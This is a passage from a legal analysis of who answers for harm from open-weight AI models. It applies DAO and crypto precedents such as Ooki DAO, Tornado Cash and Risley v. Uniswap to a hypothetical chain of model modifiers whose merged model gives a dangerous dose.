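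The federal definition is nearly the same, except that it doesn't require a lawful purpose. It covers a voluntary group without a charter whose members have agreed to promote a common objective. In 2007, a California appeals court held that a street gang was not an association because it had no common lawful purpose. A group that formed to make sexual pictures of real people with the image model likewise might not meet a definition that requires a lawful purpose. Victims would then have to sue its members individually for carrying out a common plan.

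Even if a group is an association, a court has three separate things to decide:

- whether the claimant can sue the group under its own name
- whether the group is liable for the harm
- whether its members have to pay from their own pockets

The ability to sue a group is only procedural. The claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong to make the group liable. California treats an association much like a person in deciding liability, so the association is liable for the negligence of people acting on its behalf.

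Whether members are personally liable depends mainly on whether the group seeks a profit. If it does, courts usually apply partnership law, and each member can be liable for the full amount. In a nonprofit group, the traditional rule is that members are liable only for what they did, authorized or later approved. In 1994, for example, a federal appeals court held the former US attorney general Dick Thornburgh personally liable for a bill that his Senate campaign committee had not paid. Under a California statute, members of a nonprofit association are not liable for its debts merely because they are members.

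### How bZeroX handed over its keys

The best-known case on DAOs as associations is *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*. It concerned the same protocol as *Sarcuni*, but the plaintiff was the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures and similar trades.

Traders could borrow money to bet on one cryptocurrency against another. For example, they could take a position that gained five times as much as Ether rose against DAI, a token pegged to the dollar. American law generally requires anyone offering such bets to the public to use a registered exchange, and the brokers involved to check their customers' identities. The protocol's website presented the lack of identity checks as an advantage, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022).

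Until bZeroX handed its administrator keys to the DAO in August 2021, it controlled the protocol and could use the keys to change the software, pause trading, stop withdrawals and move users' funds. In February 2020, it used them to pause trading after two attacks. After the handover, only a vote of token holders could direct how the DAO used the keys. The CFTC alleged that the founders wanted to make the business "enforcement-proof". Customers could still place the same bets and paid the same kinds of fees.

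Token holders usually discussed a proposal on the DAO's online forum, then held a non-binding poll, and then voted on the blockchain if the proposal had enough support. In September 2021, they approved a budget for marketing, development and legal costs. In December, they renamed the group Ooki DAO.

On 22 September 2022, the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, and sued Ooki DAO. In the settlement order, *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, the agency reasoned that someone who votes with their tokens has voluntarily joined in governing the protocol and so has become a member of the association. The DAO had charged fees and distributed revenue to its members, so the agency classed it as a for-profit association and applied partnership law.

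On that basis, the CFTC held Bean and Kistner personally liable for what the DAO had done since the handover. They and bZeroX agreed to pay a joint penalty of $250,000 without admitting or denying the findings, and the two founders had to stop taking part in the DAO. The penalty also covered their time running bZeroX, and the order doesn't divide it between the two periods.

### Delivering a lawsuit through a chat box

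A court normally needs proof that the defendant has been served, meaning that it received the lawsuit. Ooki DAO had no address and nobody designated to accept legal papers. The CFTC sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website, posted them on its forum, and asked the court to accept this as service. Judge William Orrick agreed in October 2022.

The DAO itself never appeared in court, but four outside groups asked him to reconsider. Two were Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, which later became defendants in *Samuels*. The others were LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and software developers, and the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for decentralized finance.

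At a hearing in December, the CFTC mentioned that Bean and Kistner still held tokens. Orrick had not known this, and he pointed out that the agency had never explained why it had not served them, according to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on DAO* (2022). He ordered the agency to serve them. He then confirmed that service was complete, in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). The DAO evidently knew about the lawsuit, since token holders had discussed it on the forum and held a poll on how to respond.

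This reasoning would help someone suing a group of modifiers who use pseudonyms. If the claimant can reach the group only through a chat server and the discussion page attached to its models, a court might let the claimant serve the court papers by posting them there.

### What the outside groups argued

The DeFi Education Fund (2022) argued that a DAO is open-source technology, like Bitcoin, and that nobody can sue technology. At the hearing, Orrick said that the CFTC seemed to be "suing an entity, not a technology" (The Block, *CFTC and crypto lawyers duke it out over service in Ooki*, 2022). In his written answer, he reasoned that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX over how it used the keys to run the protocol, so it could sue the group that took them over.

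The outside groups also denied that token holders had joined an association. The DeFi Education Fund pointed out that holders owe one another no duties, and that someone can vote and sell the token the same day, or vote with a borrowed one. Paradigm (2022) described the voters as a group that changes with every proposal. Orrick replied that members have to consent to joining, not to each decision. Someone who votes against a proposal has still agreed to help govern, and anyone who doesn't want that power can sell the token.

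He went further than the CFTC and suggested that even holders who never vote seem to belong, because the purpose of a token is to give its holder a vote. Nothing in the complaint suggested another purpose. This is doubtful as a general account of why people buy tokens, since many hope to sell them at a higher price.

Andreessen Horowitz relied on the California gang cases to argue that the DAO had no common lawful purpose. Orrick saw little resemblance, because an exchange can operate lawfully. He found a 2019 case brought by Niantic, the maker of Pokémon Go, more helpful. Niantic had accused a group of hackers of making and distributing unauthorized versions of its apps for profit, and the same federal court accepted that Niantic had plausibly alleged a common purpose. This is perhaps the closest precedent for people who modify models, but those hackers allegedly worked as a group.

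The outside groups' last main objection was that the CFTC should have found and sued individual token holders. The DeFi Education Fund feared that the agency would win against an absent DAO and later collect from people who never had a chance to defend themselves. Orrick answered that the CFTC had sued only the group, and that it was "not clear" the agency could make holders pay individually if it sought money from the treasury. The CFTC had taken a very different view of members' liability in its settlement with Bean and Kistner.

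### The default judgment and its limits

The DAO still did not respond, so the CFTC asked for a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant fails to appear. Orrick granted it in June 2023 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment*, 2023). He concluded that the DAO had offered illegal trades, acted as an unregistered broker and failed to check its customers' identities. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of the three violations. He also ordered the DAO to stop breaking the law and ordered its website taken down, which he thought might be the only way to make the rest of the judgment effective.

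The court imposed the penalty on the DAO and ordered no member to pay, so the judgment doesn't establish that voters in a DAO must pay for its mistakes. The only members who agreed to pay anything were the two founders, in a settlement that no court had to approve.

The facts were also uncontested, and in a default judgment the court assumes that the plaintiff's properly stated allegations are true. Orrick declined to adopt the factual findings that the CFTC had drafted for him to sign. He did consider and reject the outside groups' legal arguments, which makes the ruling more useful than most default judgments, but another court does not have to follow it.

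Another limit is that the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, applies to any "person" and defines that word to include associations. Orrick therefore only had to decide whether Ooki DAO was an association. A negligence plaintiff has no such definition to rely on. This matters little in California, where an association can be liable for negligence anyway, but it could matter in states that make it harder to hold an association liable.

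### Mersinger's dissent

CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger voted against both the settlement and the lawsuit. She agreed that bZeroX had broken the law, that its founders were liable for controlling it, and that a DAO has to obey the law too. But in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions* (2022), she objected to making people liable because they had voted.

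Suppose a DAO holds a single vote, on something unrelated to trading rules. One token holder votes and another doesn't. Under the CFTC's definition, the voter becomes liable for all of the DAO's violations, while the other isn't liable for any. Mersinger thought this was arbitrary and would discourage people from voting, even for proposals to follow the law. Paradigm similarly argued that opponents of a risky plan might not vote, because they could be liable for the majority's decision if they lost.

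Mersinger also argued that the CFTC had no authority for its approach. The Commodity Exchange Act holds people liable for someone else's violation if they controlled the violator, knowingly helped, or acted through an agent, but it doesn't mention membership. The agency had relied instead on three state-law cases between private parties, two over contracts and one over a broken leg. She would have held the founders liable for aiding and abetting, and wanted the agency to consult the public before adopting a new rule about voters.

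Her argument about unfairness seems right, and it applies to models as well as to trading. Her argument about authority is much less useful to someone facing a negligence claim. Fenn's user would be a private person suing for compensation for an injury under state law, like the person with the broken leg.

### Alder's chain is not an association

Alder, Bo, Dev, Cleo, Erin and Fenn meet only one part of the definition, which is that there are at least two of them. They made no agreement with one another, so they never joined by mutual consent. The claims of a common design and a partnership fail for the same reason.

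Contributors who each work on Alder's model as a hobby do not have a common purpose in the legal sense, though the user could argue that they share the purpose of improving it. If similar hobbies were enough, everyone who edits recipes from the same cookbook would belong to an association. The contributors also have no common name as a group, even if several of them put "Alder" in the names of their models.

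The user's best argument is fairness. Orrick thought it fair to treat Ooki DAO as an entity partly because the protocol was allegedly illegal and someone had to be responsible. The user can argue that somebody should answer for the dangerous dose too. But Ooki DAO was already a group, with a name, a treasury and control of the keys. Fairness can be a reason to recognize a group only if the group already exists. The user can also sue Fenn, so there would still be a defendant if the court refused to treat the chain as an association.

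Even if a court called the chain of contributors an association, the user would gain almost nothing. The contributors own no property as a group, and each would have to pay for their own carelessness with or without the label.

### A community that votes on merges

Now suppose Bo, Dev, Cleo and Erin belong to Tern, an online community that makes free models. About 300 people have joined its chat server and agreed to its rules. They vote on which merges to publish under Tern's name. Erin and one other maintainer have the passwords to its Hugging Face page, and a shared account holds $20,000 in donations for renting computers.

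Cleo proposes publishing her merge of Bo's and Dev's versions. Dev votes against publishing it because nobody has tested it on questions about medicines. Bo doesn't vote. The proposal passes by 70 votes to 50. Erin compresses the model and uploads it to Tern's page, and Fenn builds its app on the compressed model.

Tern is probably an association under both definitions. Its members chose to join, they share the lawful purpose of publishing models, and the group has a name that Fenn recognized. Their disagreement about Cleo's merge doesn't change this. The user could therefore sue Tern without identifying anyone, and might be able to deliver the lawsuit through its chat server.

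Tern may also be liable for negligence. The people acting for it published a medical model without testing it, after Dev, a member, had pointed out the danger. That warning would help show that Tern should have known better. Product liability is less likely, because Tern gives its models away and sells nothing.

The release chain as a whole would still not be an association, because Alder never joined Tern and Fenn only used Tern's model. Tern's maintainers can delete only their own copy of the model, so they also have less control than the holders of the administrator keys in *Ooki*, who could pause the whole protocol. This doesn't prevent Tern from being an association, but it limits what a court could usefully order it to do after the release.

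### Who is a member

Most of Tern's 300 participants did nothing to cause the injury. A court might have to decide which of them are members before it decides whether any of them should pay.

Downloading a model should not make someone a member, because it gives them no say in what the group does. If downloading were enough, Fenn would be a member of Tern, and so might the injured user after trying the model at home. The group would then include almost everyone it could harm, so membership would be of little use for assigning responsibility.

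Uploading is better evidence of membership, but only if it is part of a common project. Bo doesn't join Tern by posting a model on a personal page, even if Cleo uses it in a merge. Sending the model to Tern for publication is closer to joining, although someone can contribute to a club's newsletter without belonging to the club. A court would probably look for further evidence, such as Bo accepting Tern's rules or helping to choose other people's models.

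Casting a binding vote usually shows that a person has agreed to help govern the group. Ooki's non-binding polls were apparently open to anyone on the forum. Clicking "like" on a model's page, or answering a poll that the maintainers can ignore, shows interest in the project but not membership.

Maintaining a model is the strongest evidence of membership, because a maintainer can publish or withdraw the model for the group. It is not conclusive, because a contractor whom Tern pays to look after its page may have no say in Tern's decisions and would be a supplier rather than a member.

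Much of the dispute over membership in *Ooki* arose because the CFTC attached unlimited personal liability to it. A broad definition does little harm if it only determines which group the claimant is suing. It becomes dangerous when every member might have to pay the whole debt. For a nonprofit group like Tern, a court can treat all its active participants as members and still make each of them pay only for their own conduct:

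| What the person did | Probably a member of Tern? | Probably liable for the untested merge? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded the model | No | No |
| Posted a model on a personal page, which Cleo used | No | Only if that person's own release was careless |
| Made the merge and proposed it to Tern (Cleo) | Yes | Yes, if making and proposing it without tests was careless |
| Voted to publish it | Yes | Possibly, especially if they had read Dev's warning |
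| Voted against it (Dev) | Yes | No, unless Dev was careless in some other way |
| Uploaded it to Tern's page (Erin) | Yes | Yes, if a reasonable maintainer would have tested it first |

This largely removes Mersinger's objection. Anyone who voted to publish this particular merge helped to authorize the careless act, whereas a vote on Tern's logo would be evidence of membership but wouldn't make the voter responsible for a dose. Courts might still hesitate to hold 70 people liable for clicking a button, particularly if most of them reasonably assumed that Cleo or Erin had run some tests. A claimant would do better to sue the people who made and published the model.

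If Tern instead charged Fenn and shared the profits, a court would probably apply partnership law, and Dev might have to pay for harm from the merge despite voting against it. The fear Paradigm described would be entirely reasonable in that case.

### Wyoming's protection for members

A group can reduce this uncertainty by adopting a legal form that protects its members. In 2024, Wyoming created one for DAOs called the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association. The group must have at least 100 members who agree to pursue a common nonprofit purpose and choose to come under the law. Tern could use this form, but Bo, Dev and Cleo could not use it on their own.

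An association of this kind is a legal entity separate from its members. It can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Members and administrators don't owe its debts merely because of their role, but they remain liable for their own wrongs. The association may run a business and pay people reasonably for their work, including for taking part in its governance, but it may not pay dividends to members. It can also name an agent to receive legal papers, which would avoid the arguments over serving papers through Ooki's chat box.

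The law defines members broadly to include people who are allowed to help choose the group's managers or develop its policies, whether or not they do. This is closer to Orrick's view of token holders than to the CFTC's, but it creates much less risk for members because membership doesn't make them personally liable.

In 2025, the token holders who govern Uniswap, a large protocol for exchanging cryptocurrencies, voted to create an association of this kind called DUNI. They also set aside about $16.5 million in tokens for past taxes and legal costs. DUNI gave Uniswap a body that could sign contracts and defend lawsuits, and gave voters a much stronger defense against claims like the one in *Sarcuni*.

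Courts have not seriously tested this protection. A claimant might argue that a group is nonprofit only in name. Later in 2025, for instance, Uniswap's token holders approved a plan to use trading fees to destroy some of the tokens. Reducing the supply tends to make the remaining tokens more valuable, so a claimant could call this a distribution of profits. Uniswap could reply that it paid holders nothing and that their tokens might still fall in value. Courts in other states also might not always apply Wyoming's rules to injuries that happen there.

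Adopting the Wyoming form would change little for a hobby group like Tern if its members live in California, because California law already protects members of nonprofit associations. It would mainly make Tern's status easier to prove. The form would matter far more to a DAO that earns money and might otherwise be a partnership.

### What the user could collect

Suppose a jury in a state with several liability puts 50% of the fault on Fenn, 10% on Alder and 40% on Tern. Tern's share of the $1 million loss is $400,000, but its account contains only $20,000.

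| Tern's legal position | From Tern's account | From its members |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit association in California | $20,000 | Only from those who were careless themselves |
| Association under Wyoming's law | $20,000 | Only from those who were careless themselves |
| For-profit association without a protective form | $20,000 | The other $380,000, from any member the user can find |

Winning against an association is worth little unless it owns something. If Tern is a nonprofit and the user can't identify Cleo or Erin, or finds that they have no money, $380,000 goes unpaid. The user still gets $20,000 more than they would from the same people without a common account.

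The default judgment in the CFTC's case did not compensate the protocol's users either, because a civil penalty goes to the government.

An association's treasury can greatly affect how much a claimant collects. When Uniswap adopted its new form, its treasury held tokens worth more than $1 billion on paper, so someone with a valid claim for $400,000 might have been able to collect the full amount. But such a treasury can lose value quickly, and the group may spend it before the claimant wins.

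Insurance would be more reliable. If Tern had a policy that covered $1 million of harm from its models, the user could collect the full $400,000 without pursuing volunteers. But Wyoming's law does not require an association to buy insurance or keep a minimum reserve in exchange for protecting its members. Requiring one or the other from groups that publish models for medical or other dangerous uses would be fairer to victims than making every voter a guarantor, though some volunteer groups might not be able to afford it.

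## Responsibility for software nobody can recall

Suppose Alder first hears about the dangerous doses a month after the injury. It can take the model off its own page, but Erin's file stays online and Fenn's app keeps running. Alder will tell the court that it shouldn't have to pay for something it can't stop.

Whether this is a good defence depends on what Alder controlled, and when. Control is the power to decide whether something happens. A developer can have it in several forms:

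- the decision to publish, which only Alder could make
- the power to change or withdraw the software, which Alder has over its own page but not over anyone else's copy
- the operation of a service, which lets the operator see users' questions and switch the model off, as Fenn can with its app
- influence over later users, through instructions, warnings and licence terms that people may ignore

### The argument from lost control

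Alder's defence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People answer only for what they control.
2. Someone who publishes weights does not control the copies that other people download.
3. So the publisher does not answer for harm from those copies.

The first premise is vague about when control is required. A car company has no control over a car it sold five years ago, but it can be liable if the brakes were defective at the time of sale. Someone who lights a bonfire on a windy day can be liable for burning down a neighbour's barn, even if nobody could control the fire by the time it reached the barn. So the premise is false if it means control at the moment of injury. It is closer to the truth if it means control at some earlier point, though business partners can owe money for things they never controlled. But on that reading the conclusion doesn't follow, because Alder controlled the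 decision to publish.

A narrower version of the argument is sound. Failing to do the impossible isn't careless, so the user can't blame Alder for not repairing Erin's file. The user can still blame Alder for what it did before the release, and for anything it could have done afterwards but didn't.

The second premise is mostly true. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish the weights. But Alder still controls its own page. If 40,000 people download the model there before Alder learns of the dangerous doses, and another 60,000 would do so afterward, Alder can do little about the first 40,000 copies. It could still warn the other 60,000 people or stop offering them the file, although some would find a copy elsewhere.

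Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, draws a different conclusion from the same facts. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argues that open weights divide control among several parties, and that each should answer for its own decisions. The model's developer would answer for testing and release, the product's builder for what the product is allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with Drupal, which isn't responsible if someone uses its code to run a fraudulent website. But when someone privately reports a security hole, Drupal's security team is responsible for when the fix and the warning are published, because it controls the timing.

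For the dangerous dose, Fenn would answer for letting an untested app recommend doses, and Bo for making the model blunter without checking its warnings. Buytaert's approach is a good way to list what each person could have done differently, but it is less helpful for deciding how far responsibility for one decision extends. Every later use of the model depended on Alder's decision to publish, so Alder could answer for all of them or for hardly any, depending on how much of the later harm a court thinks it should have foreseen.

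### Giving up control is also a decision

Alder chose to put its model beyond recall, so it can't escape liability by pointing out that it no longer had control. The same is true of a driver who jumps out of a moving car before it crashes. Buytaert writes that if a model made mass-casualty harm much easier, its release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control.

A mistake in a model does more harm when its release can't be reversed. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Alder's model has a hidden fault that would cause $20 million of harm if nobody fixed it. If Alder kept the model on its own servers, it might find and fix the fault after a tenth of that harm, so the expected loss would be $100,000. If it publishes the weights and the fault stays in every copy, the expected loss is $1 million. The extra $900,000 is a reason for Alder to take more care before release.

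People often have good reasons to give up control. The bZx hacker needed to steal only one private key, and software that nobody can change has no such key. Khawam describes a similar risk with hosted models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all its customers. Nobody could have switched off a model that people had already downloaded.

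A court should judge a developer's decision to give up control like any other decision, by the risks and benefits the developer could foresee. The decision may be more suspicious if the developer made it to avoid the law, as the CFTC alleged bZeroX did when it handed over its administrator keys.

### How Tornado Cash worked

Tornado Cash is the best-known example of software whose developers gave up control over part of it. It is a mixer, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Every payment on the Ethereum blockchain is public, so anyone who learns that an address is yours can see what you spend. Developers including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov put Tornado Cash on Ethereum in 2019.

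A user sends a fixed amount, such as 100 Ether, to a smart contract called a pool and gets a secret code. Later, the user uses the code to withdraw 100 Ether to a new address. Anyone can match the deposit with the withdrawal if only one person has used the pool, but if a thousand people have used it, an observer who knows nothing else has a one in a thousand chance of picking the right depositor.

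Some people used it for ordinary privacy, including one who donated to Ukraine's war effort and didn't want Russian hackers to trace the gift. The Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization, used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency.

The developers could change the pools until 2020, when they held a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants and permanently removed that ability. They then set up a DAO and issued a token called TORN. Other parts of the service could still change:

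| Part of Tornado Cash | What it did | Could anyone change it after 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Held and mixed the money | No |
| Website | Gave people an easy way to use the pools | Yes, the developers could |
| Register of relayers | Listed middlemen who paid users' network fees, so that the payment didn't reveal who they were | Yes |
| DAO | Let TORN holders vote on new projects and optional features | Yes, but it had no power over the pools |

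### Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury

In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use its pools. Six users sued. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024).

The main statute, from 1977, lets the government block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. Judge Willett held that property must be something a person can own, and that owners normally have the right to keep others out. After the ceremony, nobody could change the pools, remove them or stop anyone from using them. Even the sanctions had not prevented the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. So the pools were nobody's property, and the Treasury could not block them.

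The Treasury also argued that the pools were contracts or services, which are property under its rules. The trial judge had compared them to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it, but the developers could not have shut down the pools, even to keep the hackers out. He also thought the pools were tools for providing a service, not services themselves, because they involved no human effort.

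The ruling covers only the unchangeable pools. Willett noted that developers could disconnect changeable smart contracts, and he did not decide whether Tornado Cash as a group was an entity that the Treasury could sanction. He suggested that Congress could update the statute. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025, and the following month a trial court barred the department from enforcing the sanctions again.

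Six months before *Van Loon*, a Dutch court had treated the lack of control as a point against the developers. It convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court reasoned that the software worked as he and the others had built it, and that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do so. Pertsev appealed. The two rulings don't strictly conflict, because *Van Loon* is about whether a program is property and the Dutch ruling is about a person's crime. The Dutch court's reasoning is closer to an injury claim, which also concerns what someone did before losing control.

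### The prosecution of Roman Storm

American prosecutors charged Storm in August 2023 with conspiring to commit three crimes: laundering money, violating sanctions on North Korea and running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which is one that moves money for other people. Storm's lawyers argued that he had only written software and had never held or controlled users' money.

The prosecutors therefore concentrated on what Storm and his colleagues still controlled after 2020. In a court filing that MEXC quotes, they said the developers had changed the website about 250 times between February 2020 and August 2022, about twice a week. At least 96% of users reached the service through the website. According to the DeFi Education Fund, the prosecutors also told the jury that Tornado Cash had processed more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds and earned its founders more than $12 million.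 When theft victims asked for help, Storm replied that he could do nothing. The prosecutors called this a lie, arguing that he could have changed the website to make the service less attractive to criminals.

This evidence makes it hard to say that Storm merely published code and left. How much crime he could have prevented is less clear. Anyone with the technical skill could use the pools without the website, and professional hackers were probably more likely than ordinary users to have that skill. A check on the website might have stopped careless thieves but not the Lazarus Group.

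On 6 August 2025, the jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two, as Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025) explains. The conviction rests on the narrow claim that Storm conspired to move money he knew to be criminal. Prosecutors had dropped a second claim, that he failed to register a business, after the Justice Department told them in April 2025 to stop pursuing mixers over their users' acts or over unwitting breaches of regulations. *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, likewise describes the crime as knowingly transmitting criminal proceeds.

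The trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, ruled in 2024 that a money transmitter doesn't need to control the funds it moves. The journalist David Z. Morris reported that, after the verdict, she refused to jail Storm immediately and said he had many possible grounds for appeal on this charge.

Storm asked Failla to acquit him despite the verdict. Prosecutors replied that the evidence was sufficient (CoinDesk's *Judge Should Not Acquit Tornado Cash Dev Roman Storm, Prosecutors Argue*, 2025). At a hearing in 2026, Storm's lawyers repeated that maintaining lawful software did not make him responsible for criminals who used it (The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*). Failla asked whether the government was arguing that Storm had designed his improvements to help criminals, or only that they had this unfortunate effect. She doubted there was evidence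 that he had designed them for that purpose, according to the news site The Rage.

The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026. The retrial on the two remaining charges is due in April 2027.

### What doesn't carry over to injury claims

*Van Loon* depended on the meaning of "property" in sanctions law, but a negligence claim doesn't require the dangerous thing to belong to anyone. A factory's operator can be liable for carelessly letting chlorine escape, even though nobody owns the cloud once it has drifted away.

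The pools are also a poor comparison for a model because they run on a network of computers that no single person can switch off. A model does nothing until somebody loads the file onto a computer and asks it a question. Although nobody can recall every copy of Alder's model, someone is in charge of each copy in use. Fenn could stop the bad advice within minutes by shutting down its app.

Storm's conviction doesn't apply to Alder's case either. The jury had to decide whether Storm had agreed to run a business that moved money he knew to be criminal, not whether he had injured anyone or whether a careful developer would have acted differently. Nobody accuses Alder of moving money, so it won't help Alder if Failla acquits Storm because he didn't run a money-transmitting business, and it won't show that Alder was careless about medicines if the conviction stands.

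Both the appeals court and the prosecutors asked who could change each part of Tornado Cash, instead of treating the whole project as either controlled or decentralized. A court could usefully ask the same question about Alder's download page, updates and services.

### Risley v. Uniswap

Private claimants have also sued developers. Anyone can create a new token and offer it for trade on Uniswap, and fraudsters have used this to sell worthless ones. Nessa Risley and other buyers lost money on such tokens but could not identify the issuers. They sued the company that created Uniswap, its chief executive and several of its investors.

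Failla, who later presided over Storm's trial, dismissed the case in August 2023. She thought it resembled suing a payment app because someone had used it to buy drugs more than it resembled a manufacturing-defect claim. In February 2025, an appeals court upheld her decision on the federal securities claims and sent the state-law claims back to her. According to CryptoSlate, which quotes the ruling, the court agreed that it "defies logic" to hold the developers of a smart contract liable for a stranger's misuse of the platform.

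Failla dismissed those too in March 2026, and did not let the buyers try again. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses 'Scam Token' State Law Claims* sets out her reasons. The defendants knew that scams took place on Uniswap, but general warnings and a report on the subject did not show that they knew about these particular tokens. She also held that "merely creating an environment where fraud could exist" was not substantial help. The buyers' claim that Uniswap had unfairly profited failed because they did not allege that it had collected any fees in the period at issue.

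*Risley* should help the first developer of the image model more than it helps Alder. In both *Risley* and the image case, a stranger deliberately used general-purpose software to harm someone. The user in Alder's case could argue that the model itself was unsafe, which is closer to the manufacturing defect that Failla distinguished. The buyers in *Risley* also did not bring an ordinary negligence claim for physical injury. Failla's reasoning about fees would be less useful to a developer that earned money every time someone used its software.

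### Tulip Trading v van der Laan

*Risley* was about harm that other people had caused using the software. In the English case *Tulip Trading v van der Laan*, the claimant argued that developers had to help it recover its bitcoin. Tulip Trading, a company linked to Craig Wright, who claimed to have invented Bitcoin, said that hackers had taken the private keys to its bitcoin, worth billions of dollars. It sued the developers of several Bitcoin networks, demanding a patch that would let it move the coins without the keys.

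Tulip argued that the developers owed it a fiduciary duty, a duty of loyalty like the one a trustee owes to the people whose money they manage. A High Court judge thought the claim had no real prospect of success. In February 2023, the Court of Appeal disagreed and allowed the case to continue. Lord Justice Birss reasoned that if a small group really controlled the software, it made decisions for everyone who owned the coins, and the owners had little choice but to rely on it. Such a group might have to fix bugs, and perhaps write code to rescue an owner's coins.

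The developers replied that they were a changing group of volunteers who could not make anyone run a patch they wrote, and that people who disagreed could continue with the old version. The Court of Appeal thought that a trial would have to settle how much control the developers had. It also accepted that Tulip could win only if the law developed significantly.

That trial never took place. In 2024, the High Court found in another case that Wright had not invented Bitcoin and had lied and forged documents to support his claim. Tulip dropped its own case, so the Court of Appeal's decision establishes only that the duty was arguable.

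Even if a later court accepted the duty, it would fit Alder poorly. People who own bitcoin depend on one shared network, but Fenn can replace Alder's model with another. A new version from Alder wouldn't change Erin's file. The user doesn't need a duty of loyalty, because English negligence law already covers careless acts that cause physical injury.

### Policies and bills to protect developers

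Two weeks after Storm's conviction, a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. *After Roman Storm Trial Motion for Acquittal Still DragonFly SDNY Unsealing Pends* (Lee, 2025) dates the speech to 21 August 2025. Galeotti added that if software was truly decentralized and its developer had no custody or control of users' assets, the department would not bring new charges of the kind on which the jury had convicted Storm.

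The policy gives developers some comfort, but a later administration could reverse it, and it didn't end the case against Storm. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) still advised people who develop or run mixers and exchanges to ask a lawyer whether they need a licence.

A statute would protect developers more reliably. Under the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, developers who don't control users' funds would not count as money transmitters. The House of Representatives included this protection in the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a much broader cryptocurrency bill passed in July 2025. On 15 September 2026, the Senate failed to advance the bill (CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026)). In late October it was still pending after a 49–50 procedural vote, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves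 CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first.

The protection would not help Alder, because it applies to who counts as a money transmitter, not to who must pay for a careless injury. Copying its test into a law about models would also be a mistake. Control of funds distinguishes developers who hold customers' money from those who only write code, but no publisher of weights controls the downloaded copies, so a test based on that control can't distinguish careful publishers from careless ones. A law that exempted every developer without such control would protect Alder even if it had seen dangerous doses in its own tests and published the model anyway.

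### Alder in three versions

How much Alder can do after the release depends on whether it leaves, keeps issuing updates or also runs a paid service:

| What Alder does | What it can do once it hears about the dangerous doses | What the user could blame it for |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes and leaves | Very little, unless it comes back | Carelessness up to the release |
| Keeps issuing updates | Fix later versions, post a warning and stop offering the old file | Also, careless updates or a failure to warn |
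| Also runs a paid service | Also filter or stop answers on its own servers | Also, careless operation of the service, if the bad advice came through it |

If Alder publishes and leaves, the user has to focus on the release, including any warning that should have come with it.

If Alder keeps issuing updates, it might also have to warn people about risks it discovers later. The Restatement on product liability requires commercial sellers to do this when a reasonable seller would. Whether a reasonable seller would give a warning depends partly on how serious the risk is and whether the seller can identify and reach people who don't know about it. Alder could easily put a notice on its page and email its registered users, but it might have no way to reach Fenn, which got the model from Erin.

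Under the same Restatement, a seller generally has to recall a product only if the government orders it to, though a seller that starts a voluntary recall has to carry it out with reasonable care. So Alder's inability to recall the weights may matter less than it appears, since even a company that could recall its toasters often has no duty under injury law to do so.

An update wouldn't repair the merged model. Bo and Dev would have to apply their changes to the new weights, Cleo would have to merge the results, and Erin would have to compress the merged model again. Alder could still be careless if it knew about the dangerous doses and described the new version only as "more reliable", because modifiers would then have no reason to redo their work.

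These duties could give Alder a reason to abandon its model, since a developer that stays is more likely to hear about problems and be able to fix them. Courts can reduce that incentive by judging the departure too, asking whether a careful developer would have left a warning or handed the page to someone else. American evidence law also reduces it, because a claimant generally can't use a later fix to prove that the earlier version was defective or that its maker was careless.

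If Alder also runs a paid service, its responsibility depends mainly on where Fenn runs the model. Suppose Fenn pays Alder to run Erin's file on Alder's servers. Alder could then test the file, filter the model's answers or switch it off, and would struggle to justify doing nothing after several complaints about doses. Alder might reply that it runs thousands of customers' models and has promised not to read their questions, but that defence, though reasonable at first, is weak once someone has complained.

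If Fenn runs the file on its own computers, Alder's service for other customers gives it no power over Fenn's app. The service still makes it more likely that the free release was commercial, which helps the user bring a product liability claim. But the comparison with Storm's website would be poor, because almost everyone used Tornado Cash through that website, whereas a company like Alder might handle only a small share of its own model's use.

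## Hosts, project stewards and deployers

The injured user may never find Bo, Cleo or Erin, but some organizations around a release chain are easier to find and may be able to pay compensation. They include hosts such as Hugging Face, deployers such as Fenn, and stewards. A steward is an organization that supports a particular project over the long term, for example by paying for its servers and handling reports of faults.

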